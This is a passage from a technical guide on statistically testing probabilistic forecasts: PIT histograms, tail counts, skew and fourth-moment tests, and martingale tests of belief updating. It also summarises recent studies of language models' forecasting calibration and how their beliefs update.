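The distinction could be useful for language models. A model with an old training cutoff can pass the variance test if it states enough extra uncertainty to cover what it has missed, but one that overreacts to headlines without widening its distributions will fail.

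In Wang's data, people state more uncertainty than overreaction alone can explain. Professional forecasters of American core inflation had an average stated variance of 0.213 between 2007 and March 2020, while the errors in their average forecast had a variance of 0.136. For households from 2013 to March 2020, the figures were 1.75 and 0.94. Wang favours sticky expectations and estimates that about a third of forecasters update each period. A rival theory, in which people receive noisy signals about inflation, fits the data only if the signals are typically wrong by two or three percentage points. This is implausible because inflation itself varied by less than one point.

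However, sticky expectations don't explain why households' stated variance was below 1.97, Wang's estimate for the inflation shocks alone. People with old information should state a higher variance than that. The sample period was also unusually calm, so a forecaster who had allowed for a surge in inflation like the one after the pandemic would have looked too cautious in every year.

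## Testing skew and tails

Tom and Rosa both forecast the price of wheat with a mean of 100 euros and a standard deviation of 20, but Tom gives a price above 150 euros a 0.6% chance, while Rosa gives it 10%. Tests on means and variances give identical results for both forecasts, so telling them apart requires a test of the distribution's shape.

### The probability integral transform

The most general test uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that a forecaster assigned to values at or below the actual outcome. If the wheat price turns out to be 110 euros, Tom's PIT is 0.69 and Ines's is 0.98, because 110 lies half a standard deviation above his mean and two standard deviations above hers.

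If a stated distribution is correct, the outcome has a 30% chance of falling below its p30, so the PIT has a 30% chance of being below 0.3. The same holds for every other percentage, which means PITs from many correct forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is true whatever the forecasts' units or shapes, so a tester can combine PITs for wheat prices and unemployment rates in one histogram.

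With 400 questions and ten bars, each bar should contain about 40 outcomes, with a standard deviation of 6. If the model's spreads are too small, too many outcomes land in the outer bars and the histogram is U-shaped. For example, if outcomes are normal and the model states half the correct standard deviation, each outer bar will contain about 104 of them. Spreads that are too large produce a hump in the middle. If the forecasts are too low, the bars rise from left to right. If only the upper tail is too short, the histogram is nearly flat, with one tall bar at the right-hand end.

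The four quarters in *OpenEstimate* amount to a PIT histogram with four bars. When a model states a p10, p25, median, p75 and p90, the tester can draw six bars, which should hold 10%, 15%, 25%, 25%, 15% and 10% of the outcomes. This histogram needs no assumption about how the model spreads probability between or beyond its quantiles.

The PIT needs an adjustment when the outcome is a count. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance to fewer than three hurricanes and a 30% chance to exactly three. If three form, the PIT could be anything from 0.2 to 0.5. The usual solution, explained in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026), is to draw a random number in that range. If the forecast consists of repeated samples, the tester can record the outcome's rank among them instead of a PIT. Ten samples give eleven possible ranks, all equally likely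 if the samples come from the correct distribution. The outcome should then exceed all ten samples about 9% of the time, so ten samples are too few to test a p95.

A flat histogram can hide errors that cancel out, as Hamill's forecaster showed. Grob and colleagues point out that errors can also cancel out over time, when a period of forecasts that are too low follows a period of forecasts that are too high. They tested statistical models that forecast inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. One family of models was overconfident mainly in particular episodes, including the global financial crisis in the United States and the inflation surge after the pandemic in the euro area. Tests on the whole sample often missed such failures. A tester with enough outcomes should therefore draw separate histograms by period and by subject.

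### Counting outcomes beyond a quantile

To test one tail, the tester can count how many outcomes lie beyond a stated quantile. With 400 independent questions, 20 outcomes should lie above the stated p95, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{400\times0.05\times0.95}\approx4.4.$$

If 36 outcomes lie above their stated p95s, the count is 3.7 standard deviations above the expected number. A correct forecaster would get a count at least that high only about 6 times in 10,000, so this is strong evidence that the stated p95s are too low.

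The number of outcomes above the p95 doesn't show why the p95s are too low. In the table below, outcomes are normally distributed, and three different faults each put 36 of them above the p95.

| Fault | Below p5 | Below the median | Above p95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Standard deviation 18% too small | 36 | 200 | 36 |
| Mean 0.3 standard deviations too low | 10 | 152 | 36 |
| Upper tail too short, rest correct | 20 | 200 | 36 |

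A tester can distinguish these faults by counting at all three quantiles. Testing the medians and counting in the lower tail would miss only the last fault.

Common shocks weaken the evidence here too. Suppose the 400 questions fall into 20 clusters of 20, and errors within a cluster are normal with a correlation of 0.2. Indicators for whether each outcome exceeds its p95 then have a correlation of about 0.06 within a cluster. That raises the standard deviation of the count from 4.4 to 6.3, so 36 is only 2.5 standard deviations above the expected count.

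Testing more extreme quantiles takes many more questions. If a model's outcomes exceed a quantile twice as often as they should, the excess typically reaches two standard errors after about 76 questions for the p95, 400 for the p99 and 4,000 for the p99.9. Counting these outcomes also doesn't measure how far they exceed the quantile. A price one cent above the p95 counts the same as a price ten times as high, so the tester should also measure the size of the misses, for example with the pinball loss.

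With live questions, a tester who checks the count every month and stops when it looks bad is more likely to raise a false alarm. Grob and colleagues avoid this problem with e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 if the forecaster is calibrated. A simple e-value for the upper tail starts at 1, doubles whenever an outcome exceeds the p95, and is multiplied by 0.947 whenever one doesn't. If each p95 is correct given the earlier outcomes, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947, which is just under 1. The chance that the e-value ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often the tester looks.

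If 36 of 400 outcomes fall above the p95, this product ends at about 195, compared with about 0.001 if the expected 20 do. The simple version works only if each outcome is known before the next forecast is made. Grob and colleagues use a stricter threshold for forecasts several months ahead, whose periods overlap.

### Comparing errors with the stated skew

If a stated distribution is correct, the expected cube of the standardised error $z_i$ equals the stated skew $\gamma_i$. The average of

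$$z_i^3-\gamma_i$$

over many questions should therefore be close to zero. Rosa's forecast shows how this works. She gives a 90% chance to a price one third of a standard deviation below her mean and a 10% chance to a price three standard deviations above it. The cubes are −0.037 and 27, and their weighted average is 2.67, which is her skew. If Rosa is right, the cubes of Tom's errors will also average 2.67, but he states a skew of zero.

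Errors in the mean and variance can easily distort this test. If outcomes are symmetric but the stated means are 0.2 standard deviations too low, the cubed standardised errors average 0.61, which looks like substantial skew. Halving every stated standard deviation multiplies the average cube by eight. Before cubing the standardised errors, the tester should therefore subtract their mean and divide by their standard deviation. With 400 independent normal outcomes, this correction reduces the standard error of the average cube from about 0.19 to about 0.12.

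Cubing also gives a few large errors a lot of influence. An outcome four standard deviations above the mean contributes a cube of 64, which adds 0.16 to the average over 400 questions. If a recession pushes twenty growth rates far below their forecasts, the cubes will make it look as if the model underestimated negative skew in general, even though one event caused all twenty errors.

The stated skew may itself be uncertain. In the earlier wheat example, the same five quantiles gave a skew of 0.87 with flat tails and 1.35 with exponential ones. The gap of 0.48 is larger than two standard errors with 400 questions, so the tester's choice of tail could decide the result. A tester who has only quantiles can more safely compare the number of outcomes above the p90 with the number below the p10. If far too many outcomes fall above the p90, but about the right number fall below the p10 and below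 the median, the stated distributions are not skewed enough to the right.

### Why fourth powers are fragile

One test for forecast tails that are too thin is to average the fourth powers of the standardised errors and compare the result with the stated kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. This test works worst when the real tails are heavy.

Suppose outcomes follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to have a variance of 1, and the model forecasts a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. The forecast passes the variance test because the squared errors average 1. The outcomes have a kurtosis of 9, so the average fourth power of the errors should be far above the 3 expected under the normal forecast. But that average has no finite standard error, because the standard error depends on the eighth moment of the outcomes and this distribution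 has no finite moments of order five or higher.

In practice, the result depends on whether the sample contains an extreme outcome. The chance that at least one of 400 outcomes lies more than six standard deviations from the mean is about one in five. One such outcome adds at least 3.2 to the average fourth power. The skew test has the same problem in this case, because its standard error depends on the sixth moment.

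Counts don't have this problem, because an outcome ten standard deviations away adds no more to a count than one four away. However, the tester has to count outcomes far enough into the tail.

| Event | Probability under the normal forecast | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Above the stated p95 | 5% | 4.4% |
| Above the stated p99 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Above the stated p99.9 | 0.1% | 0.52% |
| More than three standard deviations from the mean | 0.27% | 1.2% |

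At the p95 the model looks slightly too cautious, because a t distribution with the same variance as the normal puts more probability both near the centre and in the far tails. About five outcomes out of 400 should fall beyond three standard deviations, compared with one under a normal distribution. If the normal forecasts were correct, five or more would occur in only about one in 200 such samples. Tails like these could help explain why the shortfall in QuantSightBench grew at higher confidence levels.

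### What a point forecast reports

Skew also complicates tests of point forecasts, because the mean, the median and the mode (the most likely value) of a skewed distribution differ. The lognormal revenue forecast from earlier has a p10 of 5 million dollars, a median of 10 million and a p90 of 20 million. Its mean is 11.6 million and its mode is 7.5 million. A forecaster who correctly believes this distribution could reasonably give any of the three as a point forecast. If the forecaster gives the mode, the average error will be 4.1 million dollars, and a test on means will reject rational expectations.

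Forecasting questions often don't specify whether to give the mean, median or mode. For example, a New York Fed survey asks people what they believe their annual earnings will be in four months. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019) developed a test for such answers in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*.

If people report means, their errors should average zero, and if they report medians, outcomes should fall above and below the forecasts equally often. The mode is harder to test, because no known scoring rule rewards people for reporting the mode of a continuous distribution. Dimitriadis and colleagues approximate such a rule by giving most of the weight to small errors. They narrow the range of errors as the sample grows, which brings the approximation closer to the mode. The density is nearly level at its peak, so outcomes slightly above the mode should be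 about as common as those slightly below it. In all three cases, the errors must also be unrelated to anything the forecaster knew, such as current income.

They then repeat the test for weighted averages of the mean, median and mode, and keep every combination that the test doesn't reject. If the test rejects them all, the forecasts are not rational under any of these interpretations. If the outcomes are symmetric, the three measures coincide and no data can show which one people had in mind. The method is designed to remain valid in that case, and in simulations it correctly kept all the combinations.

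Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the test to nearly 4,000 answers about earnings from the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations. They could reject the hypothesis that the answers were means or medians, but not that they were modes, so people seem to have reported their most likely income. This may account for some of the irrationality that D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues found in earnings forecasts from the same survey, since their test treats the answers as means. But it doesn't explain the answers of younger people with below-median incomes, for whom the test rejected every combination of mean, median and mode.

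The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of American GDP gave the opposite result. They were consistent with being means but not medians or modes, as one would expect from forecasts built with econometric models.

A tester can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking the model explicitly for its mean or median. The tester can also compare a point forecast with the model's own distribution. If a model gives a point forecast of 7.5 million and then the quantiles above, it has probably reported the mode. That answer is coherent, but the tester shouldn't use it in a regression on means.

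### When more capable models gave worse distributions

The most detailed evidence on the tails of language models' forecasts comes from *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026), by Merrill, Lee and Karger. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the more capable models produced worse distributions on some questions.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) takes its simulated questions from Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. The model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and states a p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90 for a quantity later in the game, such as how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240. The game then continues, which determines the answer. Nine models also answered questions about turn 60 itself and made almost no errors on them, so misreading the report doesn't explain their poor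 forecasts.

Merrill, Lee and Karger ranked the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and correlated this ranking with forecast accuracy. A positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better. The correlation was 0.45 on yes/no questions about the games and −0.42 on questions about quantities at turn 270, which were scored with the CRPS.

To find out why more capable models sometimes forecast worse, researchers simulated 50 epidemics. Each model saw 60 days of rising case numbers, without being told what they were, and forecast the numbers up to 210 days ahead. During the forecast period, an intervention cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.57. In a control where the series grew in a straight line before a sudden drop, it was 0.59. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.52 for such a control and once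 calls the correlation null, but it never reports a negative one.) The more capable models therefore did worse only when the growth before the drop was accelerating.

Real series showed a similar pattern. The correlation was −0.49 for COVID-19 cases and about −0.4 for measles in American states, 16 to 20 weeks ahead. Merrill, Lee and Karger also tested 19 housing markets and 12 episodes of hyperinflation, but they treat those results as only suggestive because the samples are small. They chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because a break in the trend had already occurred, so these tests can show that the fault exists but not how often it would affect ordinary forecasts. When the models were told what the numbers represented, the reversal disappeared for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. Yet models asked about the hyperinflation episodes identified the crisis in 46 of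 48 cases.

### The Llama comparison

Because more capable models differ from weaker ones in many ways, Merrill, Lee and Karger compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, before and after the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Each forecast consisted of ten sampled continuations of the series. The table shows the average CRPS 210 days ahead, excluding the most extreme series at both ends.

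| Series and model size | Base model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, 70 billion | 3,100 | 1.1 million |
| Epidemic, 405 billion | 67,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Straight line without a crash, 70 billion | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| Straight line without a crash, 405 billion | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Larger size and further training both made the epidemic forecasts much worse but hardly affected the others. The largest simulated population was one million, so an error of 10¹⁶ cases means that the model continued the exponential growth far past the size of the population. Further training raised even the median CRPS of the larger model from 680 to 23,000. The smaller model's median rose only from 190 to 230, so a minority of series caused most of its increase in error.

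This experiment controls for the model family, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because Meta's further training combines instruction tuning, human feedback and safety training. It also used sampled continuations instead of stated quantiles, and nothing in the input indicated that the numbers described an epidemic.

### Why the scores disagreed

The extra losses came mainly from the p90. More capable models raised it to follow the growth, while their p10s stayed about as well calibrated as those of weaker models.

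Suppose two models forecast measles cases with the same p75 of 1,000, but one gives a p90 of 2,000 and the other 20,000. If there are 500 cases, the pinball loss is 150 for the lower p90 and 1,950 for the higher one. If there are 15,000 cases, the losses are 11,700 and 500. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the higher p90 has a lower average loss only when the larger outbreak happens more than about 14% of the time. A yes/no question about whether there will be more than 1,000 cases can't distinguish the models, because both give a 25% probability.

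Merrill, Lee and Karger confirmed that the question format did not cause the reversal. For the four game quantities that often decline, they turned each model's five quantiles into a probability of exceeding a typical outcome. Capability correlated with accuracy at 0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS, although both scores used the same answers. For measles 16 weeks ahead, more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds the researchers tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. The CRPS covers all thresholds, so the reversal presumably comes from very high ones, which few outcomes reach but which span a huge range of case numbers.

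More capable models had better-calibrated p90s. The models' p90s were too low on average, as the next table shows, so higher p90s brought the share of outcomes below them closer to 90%. But in ordinary cases the higher p90s were so far above the outcome that the average loss increased. The more capable models ranked lower by CRPS, though they would have ranked higher by exceedance count.

| Share of outcomes below the stated quantile | If correct | Game, turn 270 | Measles, 16 weeks ahead |
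|---|---|---|---|
| p50 | 50% | 44% | 10% |
| p90 | 90% | 61% | 21% |

The p50 row matters to anyone who relies on point forecasts. For measles, a test of the medians would have found a fault, because 90% of outcomes were above the p50. In the game, the medians were only slightly too low, but 39% of outcomes exceeded the p90 when only 10% should have, so a test of point accuracy would have missed most of the tail error.

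Measuring point accuracy might have revealed part of the reversal between weak and strong models. In the game, the gap between the p10 and the median also widened with capability, which suggests that the medians rose too. For measles, only the upper half of the distribution widened significantly. The mean of the whole distribution would have shown more of the fault than the median would, because a very high p90 raises the mean.

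### A larger test with newer models

The same team, with one additional author, has since tested 24 mostly newer models, and the reversal did not reappear. Their redesigned *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), published in November, used Freeciv, the city simulator Micropolis and the epidemic simulator Starsim. They replayed each simulated world 1,000 times from the same point to compare each forecast with a whole distribution of outcomes. On questions about quantities, the correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.59 in Freeciv, 0.82 in Micropolis and 0.75 in Starsim. In Freeciv, it was positive at every horizon.

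The May result therefore doesn't show that capable models are generally worse at stating distributions, but it may still hold for the kind of series where it was clearest. The Starsim epidemic questions included the disease's parameters, whereas the May experiments showed the models unlabelled numbers. The November study also changed the models, the game questions and the quantiles, so it can't show which change removed the reversal.

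Low upper quantiles did reappear in Freeciv. Outcomes should exceed a correct p75 at most 25% of the time, but they exceeded the models' p75s 55.8% of the time at the longest horizon and 69.1% of the time 60 turns ahead. The error affected eight of the nine question types at the longest horizon. The exception was the number of wonders (special buildings) completed in the world, where outcomes exceeded the p75 only 8.2% of the time.

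These figures come from only eight Freeciv games, and most quantities grow strongly after turn 60. A model that doesn't account for this growth will forecast too low on nearly every question, so the result may reflect one mistaken assumption about the game rather than a general difficulty with tails. A simple forecast based on how the same quantities changed in the other games beat all 24 models. Lee and colleagues also caution that poor coverage can come from misplaced forecasts as well as narrow ones.

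Lee and colleagues found the same error in the historical measles data, where 82.3% of outcomes exceeded the p75 at 20 weeks. This support is weaker than it seems because the measles series come from the May study, which used the complete season to select forecast start points before the peak. Cases were therefore bound to rise after the forecast, which makes even good forecasts look too low, much like the forecaster's dilemma. Lee and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory because they noticed the error in the upper quantiles while checking a hypothesis about the lower ones.

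Yes/no questions about rare events seem to show the opposite fault. On Micropolis questions where the event happened in at most 5% of replays, its true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Part of this gap comes from choosing the questions by their true probability, which the models couldn't know. A forecaster who sees only a summary of the city can't always tell a 1% risk from a 10% one, so their forecasts will look too high on a set that contains only the small risks.

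The prompt format also affected the forecasts. When eight of the models answered one Micropolis question at a time, their forecasts for rare events were too high by an average of 15 percentage points. With 50 questions in each prompt, they were too high by 7 points. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 on 24.5% of the single-question prompts, which used that number as an example of the answer format.

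## Testing how the distribution changes with new information

A model can forecast the wheat price once in March and again in April, after a crop report. The tests described so far would judge the two forecasts separately. A tester can also judge the change between them without waiting for the harvest.

The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the earlier probability of each possible price by the chance of seeing the news if that price were to occur, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The scenario check applied the same laws of probability to imagined news, but here the model has responded to news that has arrived.

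### Revisions of the mean and falls in variance

Write $\mu_0$ and $v_0$ for the mean and variance that a forecaster states before the news, and $\mu_1$ and $v_1$ for those stated afterwards. By the law of iterated expectations,

$$E[\mu_1-\mu_0]=0,$$

given everything the forecaster knew beforehand. The revision may be large, but nobody with the forecaster's information should be able to predict its direction. Someone who expects to raise a forecast tomorrow should raise it today. A sequence with this property is a martingale.

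A tester can check whether revisions are predictable by regressing them on anything known earlier, such as the previous revision. If upward revisions tend to follow upward ones, the forecaster is probably absorbing news too slowly. If revisions tend to reverse, the forecaster may be overreacting. When the questions have different units, the tester should first divide each revision by the standard deviation the forecaster stated before making it.

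The other requirement comes from the law of total variance. Because revisions average zero, the variance of the new mean equals the expected squared revision, and therefore

$$E\big[(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2\big]=v_0-E[v_1].$$

If a forecaster updates rationally, the expected sum of squared changes in the forecast mean equals the expected fall in the forecast variance. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) calls these quantities movement and uncertainty reduction. The paper works mainly with yes/no events, where a probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. For example, before two tosses of a fair coin, the probability of two heads is 25%, with a variance of 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. The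 average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial variance because no uncertainty remains at the end.

The outcome is the last piece of news. It moves the mean to the actual value and reduces the variance to zero, so the requirement at that step is the same as in the earlier variance test, that squared errors should equal the stated variance on average.

For a quantity such as a price, this test needs the stated variance, because a record of point forecasts can't show that a forecaster changes its forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of stated means, there is some process under which a perfect Bayesian would almost certainly produce it. A mean that bounces repeatedly between 0.01 and 0.99 would be very strange if the outcome had to be 0 or 1, but it could be quite normal if the outcome could also be ten billion or minus ten billion.

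### An example of excess movement

Suppose a model forecasts prices before and after each of 50 independent crop reports. Its stated variance is 100 before each report and averages 64 afterwards. The squared revisions to its mean should then average 36, so a typical report should move the mean by about 6 euros. If the squared revisions average 90 instead, they exceed the expected value by 54 and are 2.5 times as large as the model's variances imply. If the revisions are normal and the variances fairly steady, the standard error of the average is about 18, so the excess is three standard errors above zero.

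This result shows that the numbers are inconsistent, but not which are wrong. The model may overreact to the reports. Or the revisions may be right and the original variance too small, in which case it should have been 64 + 90 = 154. The later variance could also be too large, at 64 instead of 10. Once the harvests are in, the tester can check which numbers are wrong by comparing the squared errors of both sets of forecasts with their stated variances.

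As with outcomes, the tester should choose the reports in advance and cover enough separate events.

A simple version of the test uses synthetic series. In the earlier series, where each value equals 0.8 times the previous one plus noise with a variance of 1, a forecast two steps ahead has a variance of 1.64. When the next value appears, the variance falls to 1, so squared revisions should average 0.64. A model that revises its forecast by the whole surprise, instead of 80% of it, will have squared revisions that average 1.

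### How noise adds to movement

Random noise in a model's stated means also increases the measured movement. If each stated mean contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared revision rises by $2\sigma^2$, because a revision is the difference between two noisy means. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 5.2 euros would explain the entire excess of 54.

The tester can estimate how much of the excess is noise by repeating each prompt. If the model's answers to one prompt vary with a standard deviation of 4 euros, $\sigma^2$ is 16 and the tester should subtract 32 from the 90. That leaves 58, still well above 36. Averaging five answers before and five after each report reduces the contribution of noise from 32 to 6.4, which the tester can subtract from the figure calculated with those averages. If the answers vary more after the report than before, the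 correction for single answers is the sum of the two noise variances.

The prompts should go to separate sessions. If the March forecast is in the model's context when it makes the April one, the April forecast may repeat the same random error, and subtracting $2\sigma^2$ would then remove too much.

Noise also biases the regression test. A mean that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one, so revisions look predictable even if the underlying forecasts are perfect.

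People's forecasts also move too much. Augenblick and Rabin analysed forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. Noise alone could explain this excess only if people who believed an event had a 50% chance gave answers spread across nearly half the probability scale.

### When the variance should rise

New information has to reduce the variance only on average, so a single surprising piece of news can raise it. For example, Rosa's wheat forecast gives a 10% chance that a drought pushes the price to 160 euros, and otherwise a price of 93.33 euros. Suppose a seasonal weather forecast due tomorrow has a 20% chance of predicting dry weather. That prediction could raise the variance of her forecast by making a drought more likely.

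| | Today | After a dry forecast | After a wet forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this report | | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of drought | 10% | 40% | 2.5% |
| Mean price | 100 | 120 | 95 |
| Variance | 400 | 1,067 | 108 |

A dry forecast raises Rosa's variance from 400 to 1,067, because drought has gone from unlikely to a real possibility. Her updating is still correct, because the average variance afterwards, 300, plus the average squared revision, 0.2 × 20² + 0.8 × 5² = 100, equals her original variance of 400. A tester who treated every rise in variance as an error would wrongly fault her.

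Rosa's skew also determines what her revisions should look like. Most of the time her mean should slip by 5 euros, and occasionally it should jump by 20. If $k_0$ and $k_1$ are the average cubed deviations from the mean before and after the news, then

$$k_0=E[k_1]+3E\big[(\mu_1-\mu_0)v_1\big]+E\big[(\mu_1-\mu_0)^3\big].$$

For Rosa, the three terms are about 8,333, 11,500 and 1,500. Over half of her skew comes from the middle term, which is large because her variance rises when her mean does. A model that states a strong right skew should therefore have occasional large upward revisions, a variance that rises with its mean, or a skew that persists after the news. If it has none of these, its original skew was wrong or it is updating incorrectly.

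Skewed forecasts can also mislead a tester with a small sample. In ten independent cases like Rosa's, there is an 11% chance that no dry forecast arrives. Every revision would then be a 5-euro fall, and the revisions would look perfectly predictable. Augenblick and Rabin warn about the same problem with yes/no forecasts and suggest using the standard significance test only when the squared movements in the whole sample add up to at least 3.

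### Revisions of the variance and of the whole distribution

A tester can't simply apply the regression for means to stated variances, because variances should fall on average. *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2024) uses surveys in which American and European forecasters gave probabilities for the same year's growth, inflation or (in the European survey only) unemployment in four successive quarters. Applied to their stated uncertainty, the regression rejected rational updating for 70% to 100% of the forecasters, depending on the survey and the measure of uncertainty. Tests of whether the variances and the sizes of their revisions declined as they should rejected it for at most 17%.

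Some individuals' variances did stay flat or rise, but rarely by enough to be statistically significant. Each person's sample was small, so the tests could have missed moderate faults. The tests also didn't compare the fall in variance with revisions of the mean. A forecaster whose variance fell from 100 to 64 while squared revisions averaged 90 could pass these tests.

*Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) extends the martingale test to whole distributions. If the chance of a price above 145 euros is 10% today, the chances stated after the report must average 10%, and the same applies to every other threshold. A tester can check all thresholds together, without waiting for real outcomes, by drawing a simulated price from each new distribution and calculating its PIT under the old one. Over many revisions, the histogram of these PITs should be flat.

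In the crop report example, simulated prices have a variance of 64 + 90 = 154 around the old mean, while the old stated variance is 100. If all the distributions are normal, only about 81% of the simulated prices will fall inside the old 90% intervals, and the histogram will be U-shaped.

### Language models without new evidence

Researchers have applied the martingale test to language models mostly in settings where no outside information arrives. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) introduced the approach and illustrated it with a drug trial in which a model sees the results of 50 patients and then makes up results for more. The made-up results add no information about the drug, so on average they shouldn't change the model's prediction for the next real patient.

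Falck and colleagues tested four models that are now old (Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) on simple synthetic data. The property sometimes held when the generated sequences were short, but predictions drifted on longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. This check comes close to a test of variance, but the researchers inferred the uncertainty from generated data instead of asking the models to state it.

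In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) told two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to answer the same ordinary multiple-choice question repeatedly in one sequence, and calculated the exact probability of each option at every step. A model's own earlier answers add no information about the question, so the average probabilities should stay constant. Instead, the averages drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, which is nearly the reverse of what Falck and colleagues saw.

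Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways. They added a few "seed" answers, drawn independently from the model, to the prompt, and they trained the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones. The next table shows Llama's results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its share of correct answers.

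| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers after five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
| Extra training and five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |

The version with the most drift was also the least accurate. However, seeding made calibration worse here although it reduced drift, and even the best version was no more accurate than a direct answer. Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing martingale violations makes a model more consistent but does not guarantee that it is well calibrated.

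The most direct attempt to link violations to accuracy is *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), which treats a model's reasoning as a series of updates. A second model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability to "yes" after each step. The Martingale Score is the slope in a regression of the change in probability on the probability before it. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise further relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

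They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from Reddit's ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, under three different system prompts. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. A score of 0.037 means that if one probability is 50 percentage points higher than another, the next step of reasoning widens the gap by about 2 points.

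With debate, by contrast, 12 of the 18 scores on forecasting questions were negative, and none differed significantly from zero. The three negative scores in step-by-step reasoning are also odd, because all three came from a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing view.

Larger violations went with worse forecasts. In step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. A Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25. The association also appeared in regressions that controlled for factors such as the model, prompt and question type. However, He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate it for paper decisions, which they attribute to noise in those decisions. The evidence is a correlation across combinations of models and prompts,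 so it doesn't show that entrenchment causes the errors.

GPT-4o was also instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the probabilities may partly reflect how convincing it found a one-sided argument. Two human raters agreed fairly well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but each rated only about 20 problems.

### Language models with new evidence

Given real data, models erred in the other direction. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best option in seven datasets. In one, they had to find the chemicals, temperature and concentration that gave the highest yield from a reaction. In each of ten rounds, the models chose a batch of experiments and then received the results. GPT-5 mini estimated from their reasoning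 how much probability they gave to each ingredient or setting being part of the best combination. This analysis covers 13,484 pieces of reasoning from six of the datasets.

Akke and colleagues used both the Martingale Score and the comparison of movement with uncertainty reduction. They first showed that noise could produce a false result by simulating an agent that updates perfectly and adding about as much noise to its beliefs as they had found in the models' beliefs. Before correction, the agent seemed to overreact, with a Martingale Score of −0.035 and excess movement of 0.024. After correction, neither measure differed significantly from zero.

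For the Martingale Score, their correction uses the belief from one step further back, whose noise is unrelated to the noise in the current revision. For movement, it uses the noisy belief that two consecutive revisions share. If that belief is too high by chance, the revision into it is too high and the revision out of it is too low. The average product of consecutive revisions is therefore $-\sigma^2$ for a perfect updater, so the noise can be estimated without repeated prompts. However, a model that overreacts and then corrects itself produces the same pattern, so the method may subtract some real overreaction, a problem that repeated prompts avoid.

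Even after these corrections, every model overreacted on every dataset. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. Replacing chemical names with generic labels, or removing the chemistry altogether, made little difference.

The difference in setting is a more likely explanation than noise for why this result differs from the entrenchment that He and colleagues found. Their models reasoned about a question without new evidence, while Akke's received experimental results. A model could plausibly become entrenched in its first opinion while reasoning and still give too much weight to new data. Noise can't explain the difference, because independent noise lowers the Martingale Score, and correcting for it would make He and colleagues' positive scores larger.

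Akke and colleagues measured the models' beliefs using probabilities that GPT-5 mini inferred from the models' reasoning. These probabilities were badly overconfident, and the researchers couldn't tell whether GPT-5 mini or the models caused this. If GPT-5 mini exaggerated the models' confidence, it probably also exaggerated how much their beliefs changed. Beliefs inferred from the models' choices of experiments also showed overreaction, but a model may try an ingredient to learn about it without rating it the best.

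Akke and colleagues didn't test whether the models that overreacted most also performed worst. They note that an agent can update correctly but search badly, or break the martingale rule but search well. So of the three recent studies, only the one by He provides much evidence that violations of the rule predict accuracy, and only for yes/no forecasts.

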